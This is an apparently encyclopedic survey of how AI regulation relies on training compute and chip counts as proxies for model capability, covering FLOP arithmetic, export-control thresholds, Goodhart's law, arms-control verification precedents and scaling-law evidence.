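# Verifiable proxies for compute and capability in AI governance

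## What regulators cannot see, and what they count instead

Compute governance is the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power that AI systems need. Specialists call this computing power "compute", a word they use for both the chips and the arithmetic the chips perform. Governments worry about a system's capability, meaning what it can do, including with tools and extra running time. For example, they worry about whether it can write a working computer virus or help to design a pathogen. No regulator can observe capability from outside, so lawmakers write rules about a proxy, which is something observable that stands in for the property they care about. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and the United States requires export licences for chips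 above a certain speed.

A rule based on a proxy can fail because nobody can check the proxy, or because the proxy no longer measures what lawmakers assumed it did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) treats these as separate problems. An inspector who has proved that a model took fewer operations than the limit still needs a separate analysis to show that the limit serves its purpose.

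### Why capability is hard to regulate directly

A developer finds out what a model can do only after training it, and by then someone can copy or steal it. Running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, too few for anyone to find reliably. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) adds that serious harm could begin inside the developing company, before any release. A regulator who waits for test results may therefore act too late. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) concludes that the measure that first brings a model to regulators' attention must be available early and at low cost, and capability tests currently meet neither requirement.

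A model's capability also depends on how it is used and what further training it receives. A language model that produces many candidate answers and picks the best one outperforms the same model answering once. Post-training, the further training after the first large run, can add as much capability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, according to studies that Heim and Koessler cite. An evaluator who tests a model without these enhancements therefore measures less capability than a determined user can get out of it, and Heim and Koessler want evaluators to apply them before testing.

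Capability tests can mislead. If examiners mark a mathematics problem only right or wrong, a model may seem to make no progress for a long time and then improve suddenly, even though it was getting steadily closer to the answer. A developer might also lower its model's score on a particular test to stay outside a rule, without making the model much less capable. Training compute is harder to game this way, because a developer who uses less of it with the same methods gets a weaker model.

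### Why compute

A developer needs compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues rated each of these inputs, and the finished model, on four properties that make something governable. The ratings are their own judgements rather than measurements, but they show why compute became the preferred target for governance.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
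|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

Compute is detectable because large training runs need large machines. Sastry and colleagues give the example of 20,000 Nvidia H100s (widely used AI chips) working as one system, called a cluster. It draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. A cluster that size needs a building, a power connection and permits.

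Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can deny others access to it, and two users cannot use the same capacity at the same time. Algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone can easily copy one once a researcher has published it. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s.

Compute is quantifiable because chips can be counted and their specifications measured. An engineer can work out from a cluster's specifications whether it could train a model of a given size. Talent has no comparable measure, and the available ones, such as citation counts, vary by field and favour older researchers.

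The last property is the concentration of the supply chain. In 2020 the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC held about 90% of the market for making other companies' most advanced chips. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML builds them. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors, the type of chip on which most AI runs. Sastry and colleagues collected these shares, which date from 2020 to 2023. More recent sources give no new percentages, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that gathers data on AI, still describes Nvidia as the largest seller of AI chips. Google has its own chip, the TPU, but its partner Broadcom also orders it from TSMC. A government with influence over these few companies can therefore count most advanced chips near their source.

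The bottleneck in the supply chain can shift, however. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory limited AI chip output in 2025, while processor dies did not. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the concentration that hardware controls depend on is already weakening, while the most useful controls still need years of development.

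Compute may be easy to measure, but Ansari also objects that regulators were not measuring it themselves. The EU, US and UK approaches he surveyed all relied on figures that developers reported, and none included an independent technical means of checking them.

### The chain from item to capability

All the proxies in this field depend on one chain of inference. A visible item, such as a chip, a building or a licence, indicates how much compute somebody has. Available compute limits training compute, the total number of operations used to create a model. Training compute indicates the model's capability. Each of these inferences can fail while the others hold.

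The first difficulty is inferring the available compute from the item counted. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading AI developers do not own the chips on which they train and run their models, so a register of owners would list many chips under cloud companies and omit the developers who rent them. Most large data centres hold general-purpose computers, so a satellite picture of one is weak evidence of AI use. An owner who wants to hide a data centre can also build it underground or inside another industrial site, though probably at much greater cost.

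Available compute gives an upper bound on training compute only over a stated period, and only if the observer has found all of it. The bound is often far above the actual figure, because companies use many of their chips to run finished models for customers. Google estimated that this inference work took 60% of its machine-learning energy in 2019, 2020 and 2021. The bound can also be too low. Ansari points out that a customer turned away by one cloud provider can split the work among several providers or countries, so an observer who watches only one of them sees a fraction of the run.

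The inference from training compute to capability is the most disputed. Heim and Koessler break it into smaller steps. More compute lowers a model's loss, or prediction error, along regular curves known as scaling laws. Lower loss usually brings better performance on real tasks, though on some tasks performance fell as models grew, then recovered as they grew further. Better performance usually means more risk, but risk also depends on who the attackers are and how well society can defend itself. Because each of these correlations is imperfect, Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. The proxy weakens further over time as better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations. Small specialised models can also be dangerous while using little compute.

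Heim and Koessler still defend compute thresholds, but only as a first filter. A threshold would exempt the great majority of models and send the rest on to closer tests, which would decide most of the safety measures a developer must take. On that view, a threshold that catches some harmless models creates unnecessary paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is the worse error, and post-training and more efficient algorithms both make it more likely.

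### Observed, marked and permitted items

The visible items at the start of the chain fall into three kinds, which differ in how much cooperation the regulator needs.

Observed items are things an outsider can see or estimate without the holder's help, such as power draw, buildings and chip sales. Epoch AI, for example, estimates the number of Nvidia chips by dividing the company's reported quarterly revenue among chip types, using the company's commentary as a guide, and then dividing by estimated prices. For the period to October 2025, it estimated 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 2.54 million of the newer Blackwell generation. Nvidia's chief executive gave figures of 4 million and 3 million, excluding sales to China. Being 7% too high on one and 15% too low on the other is good for work done from public accounts and accurate enough to track a national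 or worldwide stock, but it leaves hundreds of thousands of chips in doubt.

Marked items, such as registered or location-checked chips, carry an identity that someone can check later. An essay in the magazine Asterisk outlines a chip register based on the unique, relatively hard-to-remove numbers that manufacturers already put on advanced chips. The register would link each number to an owner, update the entry at each sale, and record damaged and retired chips. It could be exact where Epoch AI has to estimate, provided that buyers and sellers report honestly. It would show who holds a chip but not what the chip is doing.

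Permitted items, such as export licences and approved training runs, exist because an authority has approved them. In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for licence applications covering certain chips bound for China and Macau. A licence gives the authority a paper record before the chips move. The copy of the US regulations that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026 required applicants to state on the form the total processing power of all the chips in a shipment. The record shows what the applicant asked to do, but inspection is needed to confirm that the chips stayed where the applicant said they would.

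### Units and conversions

One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Total FLOP measures the work done in training, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures the speed of a chip or cluster. Regulators use both, with the European threshold set as a total and chip controls based on a rate. Heim and Koessler illustrate the conversion with Nvidia's A100, an older chip that performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Running at full speed for a week, it completes about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

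US export law measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers. Multiplying by bit length offsets the speed a chip gains from using shorter numbers. One of the main US controls covers chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). The A100 has a TPP of 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above that threshold.

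To compare whole companies or countries, analysts prefer the H100-equivalent, which expresses computing power as a number of H100 chips. An A100 counts as roughly a third of an H100, based on 16-bit speed. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's cumulative stock at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) dates that figure to 8 January 2026. A unit based only on speed leaves out other things that make a chip useful, such as memory. The H200 differs from the H100 mainly in having 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80.

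Developers can estimate training compute before they start, with a rule of thumb:

training compute in FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and tokens are the word fragments in its training data. For each token, the model performs one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make its prediction. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Outsiders generally don't know the parameter and token counts, as the developer does, so they have to calculate the total from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed actually reached, and the training time.

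### The chain worked once

Under a US rule of November 2026, a data centre may offer certain foreign companies no more than 12 million TPP of computing power without a licence (summarised in National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Working out how much training that limit would allow is a good test of the chain.

The chip's speed comes from the University of Tübingen's *H100*, a specification page for one of its computing clusters. It lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second with sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros, and half as many without. The calculation assumes that all the chips work on one training run without interruption and reach 40% of their top speed, which is a round figure.

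| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TPP of one H100 | 989 × 16 | about 15,800 |
| H100s within the limit | 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 | about 750 |
| FLOP in 90 days | 750 × 989 trillion × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds | about 2.3 × 10^24 |
| Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 ÷ (750 × 989 trillion × 0.4) | about 390 days |

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites the news site TechCrunch for the same figure of 750 chips. On these assumptions, a company that stayed within the limit could train the 70-billion-parameter model above in about eight months and would need more than a year to reach the European threshold.

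The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $7 million, with H100s at $1.80 an hour, which implies that the chips work at roughly 70% of their top 16-bit speed. At that rate the run would take about 220 days instead of 390. Number format matters even more. With 8-bit numbers an H100 performs twice as many operations a second, but its TPP stays the same because the bit length is halved. A developer who managed to train entirely in 8-bit arithmetic at 40% of top speed would reach 10^25 FLOP in about 195 days, with the same chips and under the same licence limit.

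The example also shows the limits of the argument from detectability. By Sastry and colleagues' power figures, 750 H100s in their servers draw slightly less than one megawatt before networking and cooling. The largest cloud companies' data centres typically exceed 100 megawatts, so a cluster of this size would take up only a small part of one. The world's stock of chips at the start of 2026 was enough for 20,000 such clusters.

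## When a proxy works: theory and arms-control precedents

Converting a licence limit into a number of operations takes only arithmetic and a few assumptions, but deciding whether a rule should use that number is harder. Other fields have regulated through proxies for decades, and five conditions recur in their experience.

### What a good proxy needs

The drink-driving limit relies on a proxy. Police want to keep impaired drivers off the road, but they cannot measure impairment directly, so they measure alcohol in the breath or blood. This works because more alcohol makes the same person drive worse. A proxy has to rise with the property it stands for, at least over the range that the rule covers.

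The relation between the proxy and its target must also be stable, or the regulator must be able to correct for changes in it. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, gives speed limits, blood-alcohol limits and the birth weights that entitle infants to extra care as examples of fixed thresholds that work because the quantities behind them hardly change over time. When a quantity does change, lawmakers can tie the threshold to it. The European Union counts people as at risk of poverty if their income, adjusted for household size, is below 60% of the median, so the threshold rises as incomes rise.

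A rule also fails if people can reach the same result with something it does not count. A driver on strong sedatives can be as dangerous as a drunk one and still pass a breath test. Similarly, an AI developer might replace training compute with better data, a more efficient method or more computation after training.

The measurement has to come early enough for someone to act on it, and the regulator has to know how large the measurement error may be. If reported figures can be 20% too low, the regulator can lower the limit to compensate. Without an estimate of the error, the regulator can't tell how much to lower it.

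Finally, a company must stand to lose more by faking the measurement than by complying. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that a company is very unlikely to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model and then lie to the government about it, with a good chance of getting caught. This argument is convincing when the rule requires companies to report and run tests, but weaker when the rule would forbid the model, because an honest company would then lose the whole project.

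### False positives and false negatives

Even a good proxy selects some harmless models (false positives) and misses some dangerous ones (false negatives). Suppose developers release 1,000 models in a year, 10 of them are dangerous, and a compute threshold selects 30. This invented example shows why the same threshold can be useful in one role and unacceptable in another.

| | Above the threshold | Below the threshold | Total |
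|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless models | 22 | 968 | 990 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

The threshold works well as a first filter because testers examine only 30 models instead of 1,000, and those 30 include 8 of the 10 dangerous ones. It would be a poor sole basis for a ban, since nearly three quarters of the models it stopped would be harmless and two dangerous ones would remain on the market.

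Testing the models that the filter selects corrects only its false positives. If the tests clear 20 of the 22 harmless models and confirm 7 of the 8 dangerous ones, the regulator restricts 9 models, 7 of them dangerous. Nobody tests the two dangerous models below the threshold. A lower threshold would include them, but if it had to select 200 models to capture all ten dangerous ones, the testers would have nearly seven times as many models to test.

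A filter can also get worse without anyone noticing. Suppose training methods improve until five of the ten dangerous models fall below the threshold. The regulator might still receive 30 notifications a year and find some dangerous models among them, so its records would look much as before. Random checks below the threshold would probably miss all five, since a sample of 50 from the roughly 970 models there would include at least one of them only about 23% of the time. The regulator would need other leads, such as unusually strong test scores or a model's specialisation in a sensitive field.

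### Goodhart's law

People change their behaviour once a measure has consequences for them, but the table assumes developers ignore the rule. The economist Charles Goodhart made this point about monetary policy in 1975. *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes his observation that a regularity in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Keith Hoskin later rephrased the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it, according to the short history in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025). The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

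David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this happens, and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) gives a short definition of each. All four can affect a compute threshold.

Regressional Goodhart occurs whenever a proxy is imperfectly correlated with its target. Just as someone who picks basketball players by height alone will get some tall people who play badly, a regulator who picks models by FLOP will get some that used a lot of compute for harmless reasons. Hooker notes, for instance, that a model needs more compute for each additional language it covers.

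In extremal Goodhart, optimizing for a measure pushes cases outside the range where its correlation with the target was observed. A curve fitted to existing models may not describe a model trained with a hundred times more compute, or one that a developer has designed to stay just under a legal limit.

Causal Goodhart arises when the measure and the goal move together without one causing the other. Companies with the most chips may also employ the best researchers. If part of their models' capability comes from the researchers, a cap on compute will reduce capability by less than past data suggest.

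Adversarial Goodhart is the deliberate gaming of a proxy. Hooker gives an example from the 2023 US executive order on AI, which a later order revoked in January 2025. The 2023 order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A developer who kept the biological share just below half would have faced the general limit, a thousand times higher, and might still have built a model with much the same biological capability.

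The damage depends on how far the measure and the goal can drift apart. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study this mathematically. They look at the discrepancy between the two:

discrepancy = measure − goal

Selecting on a measure still works if large discrepancies between the measure and the goal are extremely rare, because a very high score then nearly always comes with a high value of the goal. If the distribution of discrepancies has a long tail, meaning that very large ones are fairly common, the highest scores may come mainly from cases where the measure is badly wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law weak when optimizing the measure further brings no benefit and strong when it does harm, and they prove that the shape of the tail determines which version applies.

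Under a compute threshold, developers instead want a low count, so the dangerous discrepancy is a model far more capable than one would expect from its FLOP total. A threshold can still work if such models are rare accidents, but it is at risk of failing if developers can produce them routinely, for example by distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one.

Developers also have more reason to avoid a rule when it costs more to comply with. A developer who only has to file a report gains little by avoiding it. Hyperdimensional's newsletter post *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* accepts thresholds as a way to make the largest developers talk to the federal government, but predicts that thresholds will be ineffective for any regulation that imposes real costs.

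### The case for training compute as a filter

Training compute can be measured early and cheaply, and it is hard to game. According to Heim and Koessler, it also has two advantages for enforcement. A computing provider can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. Training costs also rise with compute, so a high threshold exempts start-ups and university groups. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^26-operation run at about $70 million.

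The exemption for small developers shrinks over time. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, the $70 million run would cost $7 million after about seven years. Cheaper computation would not make models above the threshold more dangerous, but many more organisations could afford to train one.

Heim and Koessler's main principle is that stricter duties should rest on better measures. A crude measure that is easy to apply can justify notification, testing and risk assessment, but restrictions need better evidence, such as the results of those tests. They allow some precautions, including strong security for the model, to begin as soon as a model crosses the threshold, provided that the developer can drop them once the model proves harmless. They make a further exception for thresholds so high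 that they cover only a handful of large companies.

Regulators use this two-step design elsewhere. In its ecological risk assessments, the US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level and carries out a fuller study only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks. A platform of that size is worth the expense of an assessment, whether or not it proves harmful.

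Where to set a compute threshold depends on which error the regulator fears more. In 2024 Heim and Koessler placed the most advanced models of the day between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. A threshold above that range would cover only unprecedented models, so it would produce few false positives but might miss a dangerous model. A threshold below the range would give a large safety margin but burden many developers whose models later turned out to be harmless. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could also leave a roughly tenfold margin for future improvements in post-training.

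They are less certain about how the threshold should move. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, but they also let more small developers exceed any given capability, which increases the cost of oversight and is a reason to raise the threshold. Better knowledge of what models can do, or better defences in society, may also justify raising it. Training compute therefore meets the stability condition only if an authority keeps revising the threshold, and the revisions will depend on judgement.

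### Hooker's objections

Hooker argues that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast to support a fixed compute threshold. Her first evidence is that small models often beat large ones. Falcon 180B, with 180 billion parameters, did worse than Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, the average best daily score of models with fewer than 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years.

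These comparisons are weaker than they look because they are based on parameter counts, while the laws use the number of training operations. A small model can use as much training compute as a much larger one if it is trained on more data. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A model with 180 billion parameters would reach the same total after about 670 billion tokens.

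Her explanation of why small models improved is a stronger argument against thresholds. Developers improved them with cleaner data, distillation, step-by-step reasoning before answering, and access to search engines and other tools. Much of this adds little or no training compute. Safety training exposes the opposite problem, because two models with the same FLOP count fall on the same side of the threshold even if only one has been trained to refuse dangerous requests.

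Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale, since scaling laws describe a model's prediction error better than its practical performance. Coding ability is an exception, having improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute. But each data point in a scaling study is a model that is expensive to train, and many published laws are based on fewer than 100 of them. A regulator who wants to know several years ahead at what scale a particular danger will appear needs the kind of forecast that researchers make worst.

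She concludes that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 has a scientific justification, and that no policy using them has offered one. The lower US limit for biological models illustrates the difficulty, since a protein model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded it sixfold without clearly posing more risk than earlier models.

She would replace fixed thresholds with moving ones. Regulators would rank each year's models on an index of several measures, of which compute might be one, and examine the top 5% to 10%. This would keep the number of examined models manageable and stop the threshold from becoming obsolete. But a developer could not know before training where its model would rank, so the rule would lose the early warning that makes compute attractive. The ranking would also depend on what everyone else released. A thousand additional trivial models would pull another 50 to 100 models into the examined group,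 whether or not any of them was dangerous. Heim and Koessler mention a simpler moving rule that sets the threshold at a tenth of the compute of the largest existing model, which would let a developer work out its position in advance.

### What the filter argument answers

Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what a threshold is for. As a filter, it only needs to select a group of models that deserves a closer look and in which dangerous models are much more common than elsewhere, without identifying which ones are dangerous. The reply succeeds on this point because most of Hooker's examples of harmless models above a threshold are false positives that later tests can clear.

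Transformer adds that critics who want to regulate actual risk still need some way to choose which models to test. Testing every new model for dangerous capabilities would require thousands of expensive evaluations, which only the largest companies could easily afford. It proposes setting the threshold just above the compute of existing models, testing any model that crosses it, and raising it if the tests find nothing alarming.

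The proposal depends on new dangers appearing first in the models trained with the most compute. Transformer supports this by noting that, up to 2024, the most advanced language models were consistently those with the largest training runs. Hooker's small models are consistent with that record, since they mostly caught up with older large models, but they show that a capability first seen in a model trained with a lot of compute can later appear in one trained with much less. The filter is therefore better suited to detecting a danger when it first arises than to tracking its spread, which Transformer expressly leaves aside.

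False negatives are harder for the defenders to justify, because a model that the filter misses is never tested. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only the compute of the first large training run. Fine-tuning then used around 1% as much compute, and at most 14% in the cases they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Those figures predate OpenAI's o1, which was designed to use much more compute to reason before answering. Transformer accepts that thresholds might miss dangerous models because of o1. It suggests also counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or for running the model, or covering any model that performs as well as those above the threshold. The last option, which Transformer itself calls "a bit of a fudge", would catch more models but would require testing a model's capabilities to decide whether its developer must run capability tests.

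### Counting missiles instead of warheads

Nuclear arms control provides the longest record of proxies used between adversaries with strong reasons to cheat. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviews how inspectors checked compliance with these agreements and how often they failed.

The 1991 START I treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union was meant to limit warheads. Satellite photographs can show a missile silo but not how many warheads sit under a missile's nose cone, and one missile may carry several. The negotiators therefore attributed a fixed number of warheads to each missile of a given type. If a type counted as carrying ten, 50 such missiles counted as 500 warheads, even if some carried fewer.

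The link held because each side could check both the number of missiles and the number of warheads attributed to each. START I required missile types to be easy to tell apart, so inspectors and satellites could confirm the count of each type. Each side could check the number of warheads per missile during flight tests, when it tracked the other's missiles by radar and received flight data. The treaty banned hiding these data, with 11 exceptions a year. To load more warheads than the attributed number, a military would have had to test the arrangement where the other side could watch or rely on an untested one.

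New START, which took effect in 2011, relied on more direct counting. It limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. Each side declared its weapons and their locations, and inspectors visited to check. Serial numbers made it harder to swap one missile for another. Baker explains that detailed declarations help even when a state is prepared to lie. An inspector needs to know about most of a state's bases to prove a national total false, but if the state reports a number for every base, one visit can be enough.

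The count still depended on definitions. Russia objected that the United States had met its limits by excluding 56 submarine launchers and 41 B-52H bombers that it classed as converted and no longer able to carry nuclear weapons. Sputnik's *The New START Treaty* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, gives only Moscow's side of the dispute, but the 97 excluded items equalled 12% of the limit of 800. The treaty also left warheads in storage uncounted, as TASS's *FACTBOX* (2026) points out. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) cites expert estimates of roughly 4,000 warheads on each side, so well over half of each stockpile lay outside the limit on deployed warheads. The treaty's count therefore measured what each side could fire at short notice, but was a poor guide to what it could deploy within a few years.

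Russia closed its sites to New START inspectors in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, which also ended the exchange of data. Both governments said they were still keeping to the limits, but neither could check the other's claim by inspection. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. At the time, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported informal understanding that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. Six months later, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that there was still no treaty and no dialogue about one. Pavel Podvig of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, quoted in NDTV's *US And Russia Enter Uncertain Era As Key Nuclear Pact Expires*, considers the loss of transparency the real loss. Warheads on missiles were as good a measure of nuclear strength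 in 2024 as in 2014, but the cooperation that allowed each side to check them had ended.

### Counting nuclear material instead of weapons programmes

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has to find out whether a state without nuclear weapons is secretly trying to build one. It cannot observe intentions, and weapon design can take place in any office, so it keeps accounts of uranium and plutonium. Its unit is the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

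Baker says fissile material was chosen partly because obtaining it is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, while designing and assembling the bomb is comparatively simple. Uranium and plutonium are also fairly rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. Above all, fissile material has no substitute, so a state still needs it however much it improves its bomb design.

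The main difficulty is measurement error. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. IAEA inspectors therefore supplement the accounts by weighing containers, taking samples for laboratory analysis, and using seals and cameras that show whether anyone has touched stored material since the last visit.

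The worst failures occurred elsewhere, under the IAEA's original system, which concentrated on facilities that states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon while inspectors were visiting its declared sites. Governments responded by creating the Additional Protocols, agreements that let the IAEA inspect nearly any location in a state that has accepted one. Baker finds no known major failure under this stronger system, or under the strongest systems for arms limitation and test bans. He counts at most a few known attempts at serious violation, all of which the systems detected. This record is encouraging, but it contains few attempts and would not include violations that went undetected.

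Declarations have helped inspectors even when they were probably false, because inspectors could check them against other evidence. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of barite, a mineral that can serve as radiation shielding, for hospital treatment rooms. But the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration, and Syria stopped the deliveries after the destruction of a building that the IAEA thought was very likely a secret reactor.

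### Where AI differs

Baker concludes that verifying compliance with rules on large training runs could become about as manageable as nuclear verification. But engineers would first have to develop ways to inspect chips without exposing the owner's data, and governments would have to set up a limited system that they could expand later. He notes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones. Ansari also takes the IAEA as a model and argues that chips need to show evidence of tampering, as the agency's seals do, rather than resist every attack.

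The nuclear comparison is more useful for judging whether inspectors can check a count than for judging how much danger the count represents. Eight kilograms of plutonium will be as dangerous in thirty years as they are now, because the physics of a chain reaction does not change. The compute needed for a dangerous capability falls as algorithms improve, so a threshold that is right when governments sign an agreement will later be too high. Baker says that a compute threshold should ideally change as algorithms improve.

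Chips are also harder to interpret than plutonium. They emit no radiation, and the same chip can train a model, serve customers or simulate the weather. Their operations leave no material for an inspector to weigh afterwards. A training run produces a file, and once somebody has copied that file to another country, an exact count of the chips that produced it no longer limits its use.

One answer is to define the regulated activity by what leading developers currently do. Baker and colleagues, in their 2025 report, call a use of compute "large-scale" if it equals the work of thousands of high-end AI chips over several months. For example, 4,000 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of their top speed would perform about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. This figure will rise as chips get faster, so the definition will keep covering the largest projects. But the compute needed to reach a given capability falls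 each year. A few years after governments sign an agreement, a developer could therefore match the capability of a model it originally covered without using enough compute to count as large-scale. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that checking small-scale use would need more precise methods.

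## Measurements of how closely training compute tracks capability

To measure how closely training compute tracks capability, and how quickly the compute needed for a given capability falls, researchers have compared hundreds of models and studied cases where a developer kept the first training run the same but changed something else.

### From operations to loss to test scores

A language model learns by predicting the next token in a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts. When researchers train a series of models by the same method, the loss falls along a smooth curve as they add compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, lists the three factors behind the curve as compute, the size of the dataset and the size of the model. Developers use these scaling laws to forecast whether a run costing tens of millions of dollars will go well. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney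 (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give the usual form:

loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the other symbols by fitting the formula to experimental results. E is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes, since nobody can predict human writing perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, but each further increase reduces them by less. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the formula relates loss to the quantity used in compute thresholds. The relation is inexact because loss also depends on how the compute is divided between parameters and tokens.

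Loss is also an average over all kinds of text, so a model could get better at predicting everyday prose without getting any better at chemistry. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe how forecasters deal with this by estimating the loss from compute, then using an S-shaped curve to convert the loss into accuracy on a particular test. The score hardly moves on the flat ends of the curve, even when the loss falls a long way, but a small fall in loss changes the score a lot in the steep middle. Each test has its own steep part, and forecasters have trouble locating it until some models have reached it. A regulator who knows a planned run's compute can therefore predict its loss fairly well, but its score on a new test of dangerous skills much less well.

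### Comparisons across models

The simplest check is to plot test scores against training compute, as Denain (2025) did for Epoch AI in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, using two tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, most models below 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing. Above that level, scores rose about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, the gain was about 17 points, but the models were scattered much more widely around the trend line. On both tests, newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 beat older ones trained with the same compute.

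A single test covers only a narrow band of ability, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones all score near the maximum. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They assumed that one number describes each model's capability and another describes each test's difficulty:

expected score = S-curve of [slope × (capability − difficulty)]

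A model whose capability equals the difficulty of the test should score 50%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the real scores. Epoch AI publishes the results as the Epoch Capabilities Index, rescaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 and GPT-5 150. A model needs at least four test results to be included in the Index. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the Index moved to a new statistical method in November 2026 to give better-justified margins of error.

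Ho and colleagues fitted the capability scale without using compute, so no relation between compute and capability is built into it. When they later added the compute figures, capability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. To isolate the effect of compute, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each built by one method in several sizes. On average, ten times the compute added about 0.39 units of capability. For comparison, GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart on the same scale.

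The forum post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* compares models' training compute with the length of tasks they can complete. It uses results from METR, a research organisation that times people on a set of tasks and then finds the task length at which a given model succeeds half the time. Models with ten times the compute could handle tasks about five times as long, and compute accounted for 73% of the variation (R² = 0.73). Release date predicted task length even better. The analysis could not separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms, which improved over the same years. For example, Qwen2 72B used roughly as much compute as GPT-3.5 but could handle much longer tasks.

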